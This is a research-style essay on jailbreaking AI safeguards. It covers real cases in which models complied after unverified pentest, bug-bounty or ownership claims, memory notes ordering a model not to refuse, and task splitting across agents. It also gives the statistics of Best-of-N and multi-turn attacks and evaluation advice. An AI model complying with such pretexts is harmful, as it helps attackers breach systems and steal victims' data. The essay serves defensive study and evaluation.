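Mexico's national electoral institute said in February that it had found no unauthorized access in recent months. Jalisco's government denied that anyone had breached its systems. In April, Gambit nevertheless listed both as victims, saying the attacker had obtained about 13,800 voter-card records from the institute and controlled much of Jalisco's computing infrastructure. Oasis also had access to files from the attacker's server but included neither in its list of targets. This omission is weak evidence against Gambit's account, since Oasis may have seen only part of the material.

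OpenAI and Gambit also describe the role of OpenAI's models differently. OpenAI said it had identified the attacker's attempts to break its rules, that its tools had refused to comply, and that it had banned the accounts. Gambit found that GPT-4.1 had processed data from 305 of the tax authority's servers and produced 2,597 reports on them. Both accounts could be accurate if the models refused open requests for help with an attack but summarized server data, which looks much like ordinary system administration.

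Gambit had a commercial interest in a dramatic story, because it announced $61 million in funding on the day its research came out. But the core of the account doesn't depend on Gambit alone. Oasis found the bug-bounty story and the early refusals in the attacker's logs. Anthropic investigated, banned the accounts, and acknowledged that someone had jailbroken its model, which it had no obvious reason to admit if it wasn't true. Its statement doesn't make clear whether it had noticed the activity before Gambit's report.

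Gambit reported another such case in August 2026, according to Hyrax's *Ransomware Affiliate Used Claude Code to Plan Intrusions Across Six Orgs*. Gambit said that a suspected affiliate of a ransomware group had used Claude Code while breaking into at least six organizations, claiming that the work was an authorized penetration test.

### Claims in the logs that hackers left exposed

One case isn't enough to tell whether attackers usually need a forty-minute argument. In August 2026, Cisco Talos, the threat-intelligence group of the networking company Cisco, provided evidence from a wider range of people. Coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor save a history of prompts on the user's machine. Nick Biasini, Talos's senior technical leader, explained in Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* that the group collected histories that hackers had accidentally exposed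 online.

Talos found that most of the time, the user simply claimed to have permission and the model complied. One of the most common methods was to claim ownership of the equipment, often with no supporting detail. Talos found no elaborate encoding or other advanced tricks.

A Portuguese-speaking operator in Brazil got uneven results across 64 logged sessions. In some, the operator briefly claimed to own the site or server, and active attacks on it followed, including attempts to guess passwords. In others, the model refused to attack a live website and asked for written authorization. The operator may have been a real consultant, since Talos found test spreadsheets and a security report in a company's name. But the operator also tested passwords against a shared address after acknowledging that it didn't belong to the target, which a consultant's role wouldn't authorize.

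The clearest example in the logs of a single unverified claim overturning a model's correct objection involved a claim of ownership rather than a security pretext. A person running a bulk-mail operation wanted to send messages to tens of millions of old addresses to find out which still worked. The model called the plan "phishing-adjacent" and objected that many of the recipients had never signed up for the service named in the email. The operator replied that the addresses came from the service's own former users. The model then concluded that "the ethical question evaporates" and came up with its own innocent explanation for data labels that contradicted the claim.

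Presenting an attack as part of a contest also worked. In a capture-the-flag contest, players break into systems that the organizers set up for the purpose. A Chinese-speaking operator repeatedly described the work as such a contest during two sessions in which the agent took more than 4,200 actions. The targets appeared to be live commercial services, including platforms that carried surveillance-camera video. The agent found recordings it could reach without an account, some almost a day long. A later attempt to take over one of the servers failed for technical reasons.

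The bug-bounty claim is harder to interpret because some of the people making it were telling the truth. One user gave the model a detailed file for a real private program, listing the systems in and out of scope, the forbidden kinds of testing, and the rewards. The model helped produce more than 40 documented findings. Talos judged that this user was probably a legitimate researcher and found several similar cases. A provider that blocked every mention of bug bounties would have blocked these users too.

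Someone who truthfully claims to do security work may also be an attacker. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic described a criminal who claimed to have collected genuine bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies while also breaking into them and extorting them. If this was true, verifying the bounties would have given a model little evidence about whether the person was also an extortionist.

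#### Permission that carries over

Some attackers avoided having to repeat the claim. A fraudster, probably a Russian speaker, saved a note in the model's persistent memory, which the product adds to later conversations. In the note, the fraudster claimed to be a penetration tester, said every target was approved in advance, and told the model not to refuse or question anything. The fraudster then worked on a chatbot for cryptocurrency scams.

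This saves effort and also lets each new session start with the claim in place but without any refusals or doubts from an earlier one. The Mexican attacker gained the same advantage from the stored playbook. Check Point Research describes a phishing service whose developers built a story about authorized testing into the product, so its customers benefit from the jailbreak without writing or even seeing it.

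#### Splitting the job instead of explaining it

Other attackers divided the work so that they didn't need a convincing story. Talos saw people spread risky actions over several sessions and files, and Axios reported that some opened a new session partway through a task. The most developed example is a toolkit called Hephaestus. Its operators split an intrusion among more than a dozen specialized agents, described the tasks in neutral language, and gave no agent the full objective. Talos linked the toolkit to a series of successful break-ins, mainly in Southeast Asia, and found little or no sign that a model had objected.

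Hephaestus resembles GTG-1002 in this respect. The similarity adds to the doubt about how much the pretext mattered in the GTG-1002 case, because an agent that receives only a harmless-looking fragment has no reason to check who the user is.

### When the models objected

Talos concluded that safeguards gave little protection. Its own examples are more mixed, and the refusals failed for different reasons.

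Several models requested proof. When a user asked one model to test a company's infrastructure, it replied that unauthorized testing would violate American computer-crime law and requested a link to the bounty program or a written description of what the user was allowed to test. In another conversation, the model agreed to confirm certain weaknesses by reading data but refused to change anything on a live system, whether or not a bounty existed. The second response is more robust because a limit on the model's actions holds even if it accepts a false claim, while a liar can meet a request for proof by linking to a real program they have no connection to.

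The same users sometimes got further by repeating that the work was for a bug bounty. Repeating the claim added no information, so a model that had reasonable doubts the first time should still have had them. Talos doesn't say how often this happened or whether the users had reworded anything else.

A model could also refuse too late. One person asked for a tool to carry out distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a target with traffic from many machines, and said it was for testing the defenses of a home network. The model asked some questions about the target and then built the tool. The person first mentioned Android TVs later, while the model was helping to fix the tool, and evidence emerged that the person already controlled nearly 2,000 of them. The model then objected, and kept objecting when the person insisted that the devices were virtual machines simulating real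 traffic, but the person already had a basic working version. The refusals still had some value because this user understood little programming and needed constant help to fix the tool.

A refusal can also send the attacker elsewhere. A Spanish-speaking operator assigned an agent the role of a criminal hacker and wanted it to find weaknesses in small apps that run inside the messaging service Telegram. The first model resisted. After spending a lot of time trying to persuade it, the operator switched to an uncensored model (one without trained refusals), which did the work quickly. In at least one case, the agent copied an app's database, with more than 1,300 users and several hundred cryptocurrency wallet records. The operator no longer needed a pretext, and the first provider could not have monitored what the second model did.

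These cases make it hard to judge a safeguard by whether the attacker eventually succeeded. The first model in the Telegram case did what its developer presumably wanted, but the attack still went ahead. In the DDoS case, the model recognized the misuse only after providing the tool. Models misjudged identity only in the cases where they complied after an unsupported or repeated claim, and even there the judgment is difficult. Biasini told Axios that he had hoped for more protection but that models are "in a tough spot", since they have to support people whose job is to find vulnerabilities.

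### The attempts nobody publishes

Nobody knows what share of false security claims succeed. More incident reports of this kind wouldn't answer the question, because a person who gives up after three refusals leaves no victim and usually no report. Suppose 20 attackers use such a claim successfully and all 20 cases become public. The success rate would be 50% if 40 people had tried and 0.1% if 20,000 had, but the published cases would be the same.

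Publishers also choose which cases to report. Anthropic says the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. Talos's logs are less biased toward success because the researchers found them through attackers' mistakes, and the logs include failures. But Talos doesn't say how many logs it collected or how many refusals they contain, and it chose examples it considered interesting. For one operator who was stealing credentials, it recovered configuration files but no conversation, so it couldn't see what the operator had told the model.

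Successful attacks can also be missing from the published record. Check Point Research notes that every operation in its spring 2026 digest was discovered through an attacker's carelessness or an AI provider's monitoring, and none through the victim's own defenses. Attackers who protect their servers, use stolen accounts or run models on their own machines are less likely to appear. The record therefore probably understates the number of attacks and overstates how often a false claim works. It may also make attackers seem less skilled than they are.

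None of these publications includes the number of people who made a security claim, were refused and got no further. This is the most useful missing figure, and AI providers are in the best position to collect it, at least for the sessions they log.

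## Why a filter that usually works fails against many attempts

Probability theory and laboratory tests can show how quickly a filter's small failure rate adds up over many attempts, and where the simplest calculation goes wrong. The incident records don't show how often repeated attempts succeed.

Suppose every attempt at a refused goal has the same probability p of succeeding, and no attempt affects another. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. Two attempts both fail with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and N attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The attacker needs only one success, so the chance of getting it is whatever remains:

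P(at least one success in N attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If a filter stops 98% of attempts (p = 2%), the chance that 50 attempts all fail is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so the attacker has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. That chance first exceeds 50% at the 35th attempt and reaches 87% after 100.

| Attempts | p = 2% | p = 1% | p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 18% | 10% | 1% |
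| 50 | 64% | 39% | 5% |
| 100 | 87% | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 63% |

If the chance that a single attempt succeeds is cut to a tenth, the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same overall chance of success. That helps a great deal against someone typing by hand and much less against a program that sends the requests. The other way to lower the attacker's overall chance is to limit the number of attempts, which monitoring does when it ends a session or suspends an account.

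### What has to differ between attempts

The formula applies only when each attempt has a fresh chance of success, so something must change between attempts. The user can reword the request, or the model can sample a different reply to the same words. A safeguard's verdict may also vary if it is sampled, for instance when the model writes an opinion on whether a request is harmful before answering it.

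If none of these changes, repeating a message doesn't help the attacker, because a deterministic classifier gives every copy the same score. If such a classifier stops 98% of harmful requests, it lets the same 2% through every time, so an attacker who sends each request 100 times still succeeds with only 2% of them. Two filters that each stop 98% of harmful requests can therefore perform very differently against a persistent user.

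Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, proved this for image classifiers, some of which add random noise to each picture to protect against tampering. They named the weakness the "nag factor", after research on children who keep asking until a parent gives in. A randomized classifier that labels a tampered picture correctly 95% of the time will get 20 copies in a row right only 36% of the time. If its designers fix the noise in advance, it gives the same answer for every copy. But fixing the noise can reduce accuracy. Against a strong attack that didn't rely on repetition, one defense's accuracy fell from 88% to 67% with a single noise pattern, though alternating between two patterns raised it to 83%.

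Rewording a request gives even a deterministic classifier new text to judge. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) placed the classifier Llama Guard 3 in front of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, and made 100 attempts at each of 100 harmful goals. Repeating the plain requests word for word achieved 5 goals, and paraphrasing them achieved 52. Without the classifier, the same two methods achieved 52 and 69, so the classifier protected the model well against repetition but poorly against rewording. A new wording helps the attacker only if it changes something the classifier responds to, and the most effective kind of variation differed between the two classifiers they compared.

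If no classifier blocks it, a repeated harmful request can succeed just because the model samples its answers randomly. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023. It answered none of them when asked once. When they sent each request 100 times in the same words, at the software's default randomness setting, the model gave at least one harmful answer to half of them, according to the strictest of their automated evaluators.

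Engineers call the setting that controls this randomness the temperature. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, varied it on two Llama 2 models. The chance that a single reply was harmful stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, but the chance of at least one harmful reply in 49 rose with the temperature. At higher settings, many goals succeeded less often, while others that had practically never succeeded began to succeed occasionally. This hardly changed the average, but it made those other goals achievable for someone who asks 49 times.

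### When some goals are harder than others

The average value of p is therefore not enough to predict how many harmful goals an attacker will reach through repeated attempts. Suppose p is 4% for half of the goals and zero for the other half. The average is still 2%. After 100 attempts at each goal, the attacker has reached 98% of the first half and none of the second, or 49% overall. The simple formula predicts 87%. For a given average, any spread in difficulty lowers the share of goals that an attacker reaches with two or more attempts, because the easy goals are reached early and later attempts go to the hard ones.

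Real goals do not divide so neatly. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the spread of p across goals with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve over the numbers from 0 to 1. Two parameters, a and b, set the curve's shape, and its average is a/(a + b). With a = 0.5 and b = 24.5, the average is again 2%, but about two-thirds of goals are harder than average, and about one in six has p below 0.1%.

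Among goals that have already withstood N attempts, the average chance that the next attempt succeeds is a/(a + b + N). In this example it starts at 0.5/25, or 2%. After 25 failures it is 1%, and after 100 failures it is 0.4%. No goal has become harder. The ones still standing are simply the ones that were hard from the start. Multiplying together the chances of failure at each step gives the average survival, meaning the share of goals not yet reached:

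Survival after N attempts = [b/(a + b)] × [(b + 1)/(a + b + 1)] × … × [(b + N − 1)/(a + b + N − 1)]

When N is large, this product shrinks in proportion to N^(−a). With a = 0.5, the attacker needs four times as many attempts to halve the number of goals not yet achieved.

| Attempts | Every goal has p = 2% | Beta(0.5, 24.5), average 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 16% |
| 50 | 64% | 43% |
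| 100 | 87% | 56% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 85% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 95% |

Published results for a commercial model show the same flattening. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan found that strong prompt injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. The simple formula, which assumes every case is equally hard, gives about 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred.

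Feng and colleagues made 100 attempts at each of 159 harmful goals, fitted the Beta model's a and b to the results, and predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts. Across three attack methods, two models and two automated judges, their predictions missed by 1.7 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which assumed that each goal's true success rate equaled its observed rate, missed by 12.0 points. It treated a goal with no successes in 100 attempts as impossible, although later attempts succeeded on many such goals.

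Feng and colleagues also found that one attack on GPT-4.1 mini was less successful than another at the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. Single-attempt tests would therefore have ranked the two attacks in the wrong order for an attacker willing to try fifteen times. By the paper's own formula, a small value of a makes survival fall slowly and raises the number of attempts an attacker needs, so Feng and colleagues are mistaken when they write that risk grows rapidly with N when a is small.

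### Best-of-N and the dispute over its curve

The forecasting work grew out of an experiment reported in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024). A program made small random changes to a harmful request and sent it, repeating this until a reply counted as harmful or it had made 10,000 attempts. The experiment covered 159 requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of them when asked once in plain form. Under repeated attempts, it answered 41% within 100 tries and 78% within 10,000. GPT-4o answered 89% within 10,000.

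Repeated attempts succeeded partly because the requests were altered and partly because the models' replies varied randomly. After 500 attempts, altered requests had succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many goals as unaltered ones on three models, and repeating unaltered requests at temperature zero helped very little. But when the researchers sent a successful altered request again, it worked only about 20% of the time.

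Providers have since replaced these models, so the percentages are out of date. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tested automated attacks using 7,826 harmful requests and found that fixed disguises had almost stopped working. Most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adapted to the model's replies. Random changes differ slightly from fixed disguises, but a current model would probably resist the 2024 program much better.

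The shape of the curve has held up longer than the measured success rates. Hughes and colleagues found that the negative logarithm of the success rate fell roughly as a power of the number of attempts, N. Once the attacker has achieved most goals, this quantity is close to the share of goals not yet achieved. Using the first 1,000 attempts, they could predict the success rate after 10,000 with an average error of 4.6 percentage points across text, image and audio attacks.

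This was puzzling, because for any single goal the chance of continued failure is (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially, much faster than a power law. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) re-examined the same data and confirmed that each goal followed its own exponential curve. The power law appeared only in the average across goals. At any point, the goals not yet achieved are mostly those with tiny values of p, and if there are enough of them, their exponential curves add up to a power law.

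They proved that this happens, under mild conditions, exactly when the number of goals with very small p follows a power law near zero. A Beta distribution has that property, and its parameter a becomes the exponent. This also explains an exception, Llama 3 8B, where the success rate rose faster than any power law. The program reached every goal on that model, so no very hard goals were left to slow the rise.

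In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes the power law. The paper's model, which borrows from the physics of glass, places each goal behind a barrier, and p falls exponentially with the barrier's height. If the heights follow a bell curve, p follows a log-normal distribution, which contains fewer extremely hard goals than a Beta distribution. The exponent should then keep rising as attempts accumulate.

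Biroli fitted the model to five open language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and ran up to 10,000 attempts per goal on two of them, both Qwen models. The measured exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts. Doubling the attempts achieves 7% of the remaining goals when the exponent is 0.1, and 75% when it is 2.

Part of that rise would occur under the Beta model too, because its exponent starts low and approaches a only when N is much larger than a + b. The stronger evidence against the Beta model is that Biroli saw no sign of the exponent leveling off and that the log-normal model forecast better. When both were fitted to at most 100 attempts and extended to 10,000, the log-normal model's estimate of the surviving share was typically off by a factor of 1.2, while the Beta model's was off by factors of about 1.7 and 1.9 on the two AI models.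 On the smaller AI model, the two forecasts were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts.

A limited set of goals can also change the shape of the curve. Once the attacker has reached nearly every goal, the hardest one determines survival, which then falls exponentially. Biroli argues that this explains an exponential phase that other researchers had taken for a property of the models. The same effect somewhat weakens Biroli's own evidence. On the smaller Qwen model, under the more lenient of two automated judges, the hardest of the 400 goals starts to determine survival after only about 100 attempts, which leaves a short range in which to observe the drift.

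The experiments have other limits. Most of them added noise to the numbers that represent the text inside the model, which a user of a hosted service cannot do. However, a check on one model using ordinary text changes fitted the same pattern. The attempts were also independent, so none of these curves covers attackers who learn from refusals.

For someone estimating risk, the dispute matters mainly beyond a few hundred attempts. If the exponent keeps rising, a fixed power law fitted to a small test will underestimate how often a very persistent attacker succeeds. Hughes and colleagues had noticed a hint of this in 2024, when their forecasts were consistently too low for the models with the highest final success rates.

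### Two defenses that looked twenty times apart

Zhang and colleagues also measured how misleading a single-attempt score can be. They tested two defenses on another small open model, Gemma 2 9B. One was SAGE, a self-check that instructs the model to assess the request and then answer or refuse in the same reply. The other was Llama Guard 3, the separate classifier. For each of 100 harmful goals, they sent the same disguised prompt 100 times against each defense.

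| | Self-check | Separate classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempts that failed | 99.8% | 95.6% |
| Goals that the equal-p formula predicts after 100 attempts | 18 of 100 | 99 of 100 |
| Goals actually reached after 100 attempts | 12 of 100 | 10 of 100 |

On single attempts, the classifier failed about twenty times as often as the self-check. After 100 attempts, both had failed on almost the same number of goals. With a sample of 100, the difference between 12 and 10 could easily be due to chance. The formula's estimate is fairly close for the self-check (21 with the unrounded failure rate) but very far off for the classifier.

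Each defense faced 10,000 attempts. Based on the published rates, about 23 got past the self-check, almost all by rare chance, and they were spread over 12 goals, or roughly two per goal. About 444 got past the classifier, but on only 10 goals, or roughly 44 per goal. Once a disguised request had got past the classifier, it tended to do so again, and these repeat successes added no new goals.

Nobody tested more than 100 attempts, but that difference also suggests what would happen. A defense that fails on many goals only once or twice in 100 attempts would probably fail on others in the next few hundred. The number of goals the classifier failed on was probably closer to its maximum, as long as the wording stayed the same.

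Zhang and colleagues count an attempt as stopped whenever it produced no harmful answer, whatever the reason. The classifier blocked 92.5% of the attempts. In the other stopped attempts, the classifier didn't step in, but the model still gave no harmful answer. The self-check can't block anything itself, so all of its refusals came from the model. The percentage of attempts stopped therefore doesn't measure how well either filter recognizes attacks.

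To test whether randomness in the self-check's verdict was the weak point, the researchers set the model's temperature to zero. The number of goals lost with the self-check fell from 12 to 0. Some of that drop would have happened anyway, since temperature also affects the answers, and losses fell from 97 to 74 even with no defense. Losses fell from 10 to 9 with Llama Guard 3, and from 21 to 17 with a third defense, which asks a separate model at temperature zero whether the request is harmful. The self-check showed the largest relative drop on all four models tested, although on the largest model the gap between it and the third defense was too uncertain to be conclusive.

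Zhang and colleagues recommend making the safety decision in a separate, deterministic step, so that an attacker cannot get a different verdict by repeating the same request. This advice is consistent with their data and with the older result on image classifiers, but it does not address attackers who reword the request. They also did not measure how many legitimate requests such a step would refuse or how much it would slow the service.

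### Whether persistence works eventually

Hughes and colleagues wrote that, on current trends, their method "may eventually jailbreak any target request", but that confirming this would require many more attempts. The formula implies the same for any request where p is above zero, because the chance of at least one success then approaches 100% as N grows. But if p is one in a million, an attacker needs about 693,000 attempts for even odds, and if p is zero, no number of attempts is enough.

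If the chance p that an attempt succeeds is very small, tests cannot distinguish it from zero. Under stricter judging than in Biroli's main analysis, all 10,000 attempts failed for up to 43 of the 400 goals. For each of those goals, that rules out a p above about 0.03% with 95% confidence. Some may have a p of 0.01%, in which case another 7,000 attempts would give the attacker an even chance of success, and some may be impossible to achieve with that kind of attack.

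An attack's success rate depends on the setting as well as the goal. In Anthropic's prompt-injection tests of Claude Opus 4.6, reported by VentureBeat, the attack failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model used a computer's graphical interface, with extended reasoning and no added safeguards, the attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. Added safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. If every attempt in every case had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the attacker would almost certainly have succeeded within 200 attempts. Some cases must therefore have been much harder than others, or the attempts must have been too similar to be independent.

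Attempts that have something in common tend to fail together. Suppose an attacker makes 100 attempts by trying ten ideas in ten trivially different forms each, and all the forms of one idea succeed or fail together. If each idea has a 2% chance of success, the attacker's overall chance is 18%, the same as for ten independent attempts, instead of the 87% that 100 independent attempts would give. Biroli proved a milder version of this for the Best-of-N setting, showing that sampling several replies to one altered request can never achieve more than sampling the same number of replies, each to a freshly altered request.

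This overlap makes a long run of failures less reassuring than it looks. In June 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) commented on a public challenge in which about 6,000 attempts to attack an AI assistant had failed. He thought newer training made such attacks much harder, but wrote that the failures did not guarantee that someone with a more sophisticated approach would also fail. If all 6,000 attempts had been independent, with the same p, their failure would show that p was below about 0.05%. The failures are weak evidence about any kind of attack that nobody in the group tried.

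A real attacker usually wants one particular thing, and a benchmark average is a poor guide to their chance of getting it. If each attempt has a 10% chance of working, they will probably succeed within seven attempts. At 0.001%, they would still succeed eventually if they could keep trying, but they will probably run out of time or money, or lose the account, first.

### What evaluators should report

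Evaluating a filter requires, at a minimum, separating the share of attempts that succeed from the share of goals reached at least once. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) gives both. In cybersecurity, influence operations and some other areas, individual attempts rarely worked, but a persistent automated search succeeded in most scenarios. In biology and chemistry, the search succeeded in fewer than half. A reader who saw only the first measure would think the model was safe in all of these areas.

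A success rate also means little without the number of attempts behind it. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a paper that reported 89% success for its own attack and 31% for an older one. The newer attack had 392 attempts at each goal, compared with one for the older attack. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that evaluators choose several values of N, the number of attempts, before the test, report the results for all of them with confidence intervals, and explain what happens when an attack succeeds early. Choosing N in advance prevents an evaluator from picking the value that gives the most flattering result. The intervals matter because samples are small. If an attack succeeds on 12 of 100 goals, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 20%.

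VentureBeat compared four companies' published tests for prompt injection as of mid-2026 and found that only Anthropic showed how attackers' success grew with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score, and neither Google nor Meta published a multi-attempt result.

Reports should also state what changed between attempts and check that it actually changed. In an early version of their experiment, Zhang and colleagues found that the 100 attempts at each goal were one attempt copied 100 times, because neither the request nor the model's settings varied. Each reply looked genuine, so reading them would not have exposed the mistake. They now suggest counting the distinct replies, but caution that a filter's standard refusal message will always repeat.

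Errors by the judge, usually another AI model that labels replies as harmful or harmless, also accumulate. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, independently each time, it will count about 63% of goals as achieved after 100 attempts at each, even if every attempt failed. In Nguyen and colleagues' test of repeated requests, a simple check for missing refusal phrases gave a success rate of 100%, twice the strictest evaluator's figure, and some of the replies it counted were incoherent or off topic. Biroli had people check samples of one model's replies that two judges had flagged as harmful. They agreed with 14% of one judge's flags and 79% of the other's. A report should therefore give the judge's error rates, preferably measured on the kind of replies the attack produces.

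The definition of harm can change the result as much as the judge does. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests on Llama 3.1 8B, the attacker got past the self-check for 67 of 100 goals. Only 24 of those produced specific, usable instructions, and that count is a closer measure of the damage that could follow.

Finally, evaluators can publish the number of attempts and successes for each goal instead of only an average. If k of M recorded attempts at a goal succeeded, the chance that a random selection of N of them contains at least one success is 1 − C(M − k, N)/C(M, N), where C(x, y) is the number of ways to choose y items from x. For a goal reached twice in 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 19%. Readers could then calculate the rate for any N up to M, count the goals that no attempt achieved, and fit their own model of the curve. For forecasts beyond M,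 *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) suggests that developers build their test sets from past usage and track the highest probability of a harmful response found so far, because the few most vulnerable requests will produce the first failures once a model is in wide use.

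## What changes when each attempt builds on the last

The formula for independent attempts assumes that nothing carries over from one attempt to the next. But a person who has just read a refusal can use it, and a model reads the tenth message of a conversation together with the nine before it. The chance of success can then differ at every step. If p(i) is the chance that attempt i succeeds after all the earlier ones have failed, then:

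P(at least one success in N attempts) = 1 − (1 − p(1)) × (1 − p(2)) × … × (1 − p(N))

If each of five attempts has a 2% chance of getting past the filter, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10%. If the attacker learns something each time and the chance per attempt rises from 2% to 4%, 6%, 8% and 10%, the overall chance is about 27%. If the first idea was the best one and the chance halves with each attempt, the overall chance is under 4%.

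### What a refusal gives away

Someone who guesses a number between 1 and 1,000 at random, repeats included, and is told only whether each guess is right needs 693 guesses for an even chance of success. Someone who remembers the wrong guesses and avoids repeating them needs 500. Someone who is also told "too high" or "too low" needs at most ten, because guessing the middle of the remaining range halves it each time.

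Some refusals are almost as informative as "too high" in a guessing game. If the model explains which part of a request it objected to, the user can drop that part or add a justification for it. Even when the model gives no explanation, the user learns that this version failed. *Proactive defense against LLM Jailbreak* (2025) describes an experiment in which an attacker used accurate refusals to refine its requests and reached a 100% success rate by the fifth step. The paper compares such a defense to a "high-quality verifier" working for the attacker. Less predictable refusals would make this feedback less reliable, but they would also give a repeated request a new chance of succeeding each time.

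Explaining less can hurt honest users. *FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) studies guardrails that check each action an AI agent proposes and write a message when they block one. In its example, a user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment, but an attacker has added an instruction to send the money to a different account. The guardrail blocks the payment. If its message is vague, the agent gives up and the rent payment isn't adjusted. If the message says that a new recipient must appear in at least two transaction records, the attacker can forge a second record. If it instead says that the user authorized a new amount but not a new recipient, the agent can correct the payment, and the attacker doesn't learn of a condition to fake.

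In tests, attacks succeeded 30.3% of the time against a guardrail that explained nothing and 39.3% against one with hand-written rules about what to disclose. A guardrail trained against an automated attacker to learn what to disclose allowed 31.1%, and it completed 9.8 percentage points more of the legitimate tasks under attack. Careful explanations can help honest users with little loss of security, but plausible rules may not be careful enough.

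A filter that scores each request separately has no access to earlier versions. It may be scoring the fifth version of a request it has already blocked four times, and the only change from the fourth may be the detail that the last refusal mentioned. That change can reveal more about the user's purpose than either version does alone.

### When a request looks like a continuation

A tutoring service might allow hints but not full solutions to graded homework. A pupil who has to solve 3x + 7 = 22 asks what to do first, and the model suggests subtracting 7 from both sides. The pupil then asks what 22 − 7 is, what to do with 3x = 15, and what 15 ÷ 3 is. Each reply is an acceptable hint or a piece of arithmetic. Finally, the pupil asks the model to write the steps out neatly. This looks like a request for formatting, but the result is the complete solution, which the service would have refused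 to give at the start.

A filter that checks only the final message misses the equation, the earlier answers and the direction of the conversation. That direction doesn't prove bad intent, though, because tutoring is supposed to go one step at a time and an honest pupil could ask the same questions.

In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) studied how earlier turns in a conversation affect the activations of a small model, Llama 3 8B. They trained a classifier on these activations to tell harmful replies from harmless ones, and it was more than 99% accurate on single exchanges. They then took five conversations that had gradually led to a harmful reply, and gave the model each of those replies with varying amounts of the conversation before it. The more earlier turns they included, the less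 of the reply the classifier labeled harmful, even though the wording of the reply was the same.

The readings were nearly identical when the researchers presented the whole conversation, including the model's answers, as one long user message. The surrounding text therefore seems to matter more than any tendency of the model to stay consistent with its own earlier answers.

The model had the entire conversation available and still represented the reply as less harmful, which suggests that giving a safeguard the earlier messages may not be enough. The evidence is limited to five conversations with one small 2024 model and a hardened variant of it, and the readings don't prove that the shift caused the model to comply.

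Sometimes the earlier turns matter mainly because they show the attacker what to ask next. In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) found that they could remove an average of about half the attacker's messages from a successful conversation and still get the same result. The attacker may still have needed the removed messages to work out the remaining ones.

### Dividing a job into harmless parts

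The pupil could also ask the four questions in four new sessions. The session that contains only "What is 15 ÷ 3?" has no equation and no sign of homework, so no filter should block that question.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes direct harm, where a single message carries out a harmful purpose, from harm that arises only in context. It defines a set of messages as realizing a harmful purpose when their contents together entail that purpose. In task splitting, the whole set entails the purpose but no single message does.

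In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) built 253 harmful tasks for AI agents and had a language model divide them into an average of six parts each. They showed each part on its own to three guard models, which are classifiers trained to recognize unsafe requests. The guard models rated about 97% of the parts as harmless. Agents refused the undivided tasks far more often than the divided ones.

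The guard models were mostly right, because the researchers had designed each part to be harmless on its own. A filter that checks each request separately has no access to the other parts or to how their results fit together. The attacker may combine the results on their own computer, where the provider can't see it.

Splitting a job has one disadvantage for the attacker, because every part has to get through, whereas repeating a whole request takes only one success. If a filter had an independent 3% chance of flagging each of six parts, it would flag at least one part in about 17% of jobs. But the attacker would then have to retry only whatever was flagged, and the filter could not connect it with the other parts.

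### One conversation, several branches or separate sessions

Li and colleagues, whose August 2026 survey covers 45 multi-turn methods, distinguish three ways an attack can be spread over conversations.

| Class | How the attempts are connected | What a defender needs to see |
|---|---|---|
| Single-session | Each message continues one conversation | The whole conversation |
| Shared-state | Several branches pursue the same goal, and the attacker uses what one reveals to guide the others | The branches and the links between them |
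| Isolated cross-session | Each session handles a different part of the goal, and the attacker combines the results elsewhere | All the sessions and how their results fit together |

A user who rewinds a conversation to remove a refusal also creates a branch, even without starting a new session, because the old and new versions share a beginning. Shared-state attacks leave several conversations about the same subject, which a defender can look for, whereas the sessions of an isolated attack may appear unrelated.

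Li and colleagues ran experiments only on attacks that follow a single conversation. They analyzed the other two classes from published designs because they found no implementations suitable for controlled tests. Their results therefore don't show how much branching or splitting adds to an attacker's chances.

### How much more often conversations succeed

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) found that human testers reached success rates above 70% against defenses where automated, single-message attacks had reported single-digit rates. Up to three experienced testers attempted each goal by conversing with a protected model, with at most 30 minutes each. About 92% of the successes took more than one turn. The researchers urged caution about the comparison because the human testers differed from the automated attacks in more than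 the number of turns.

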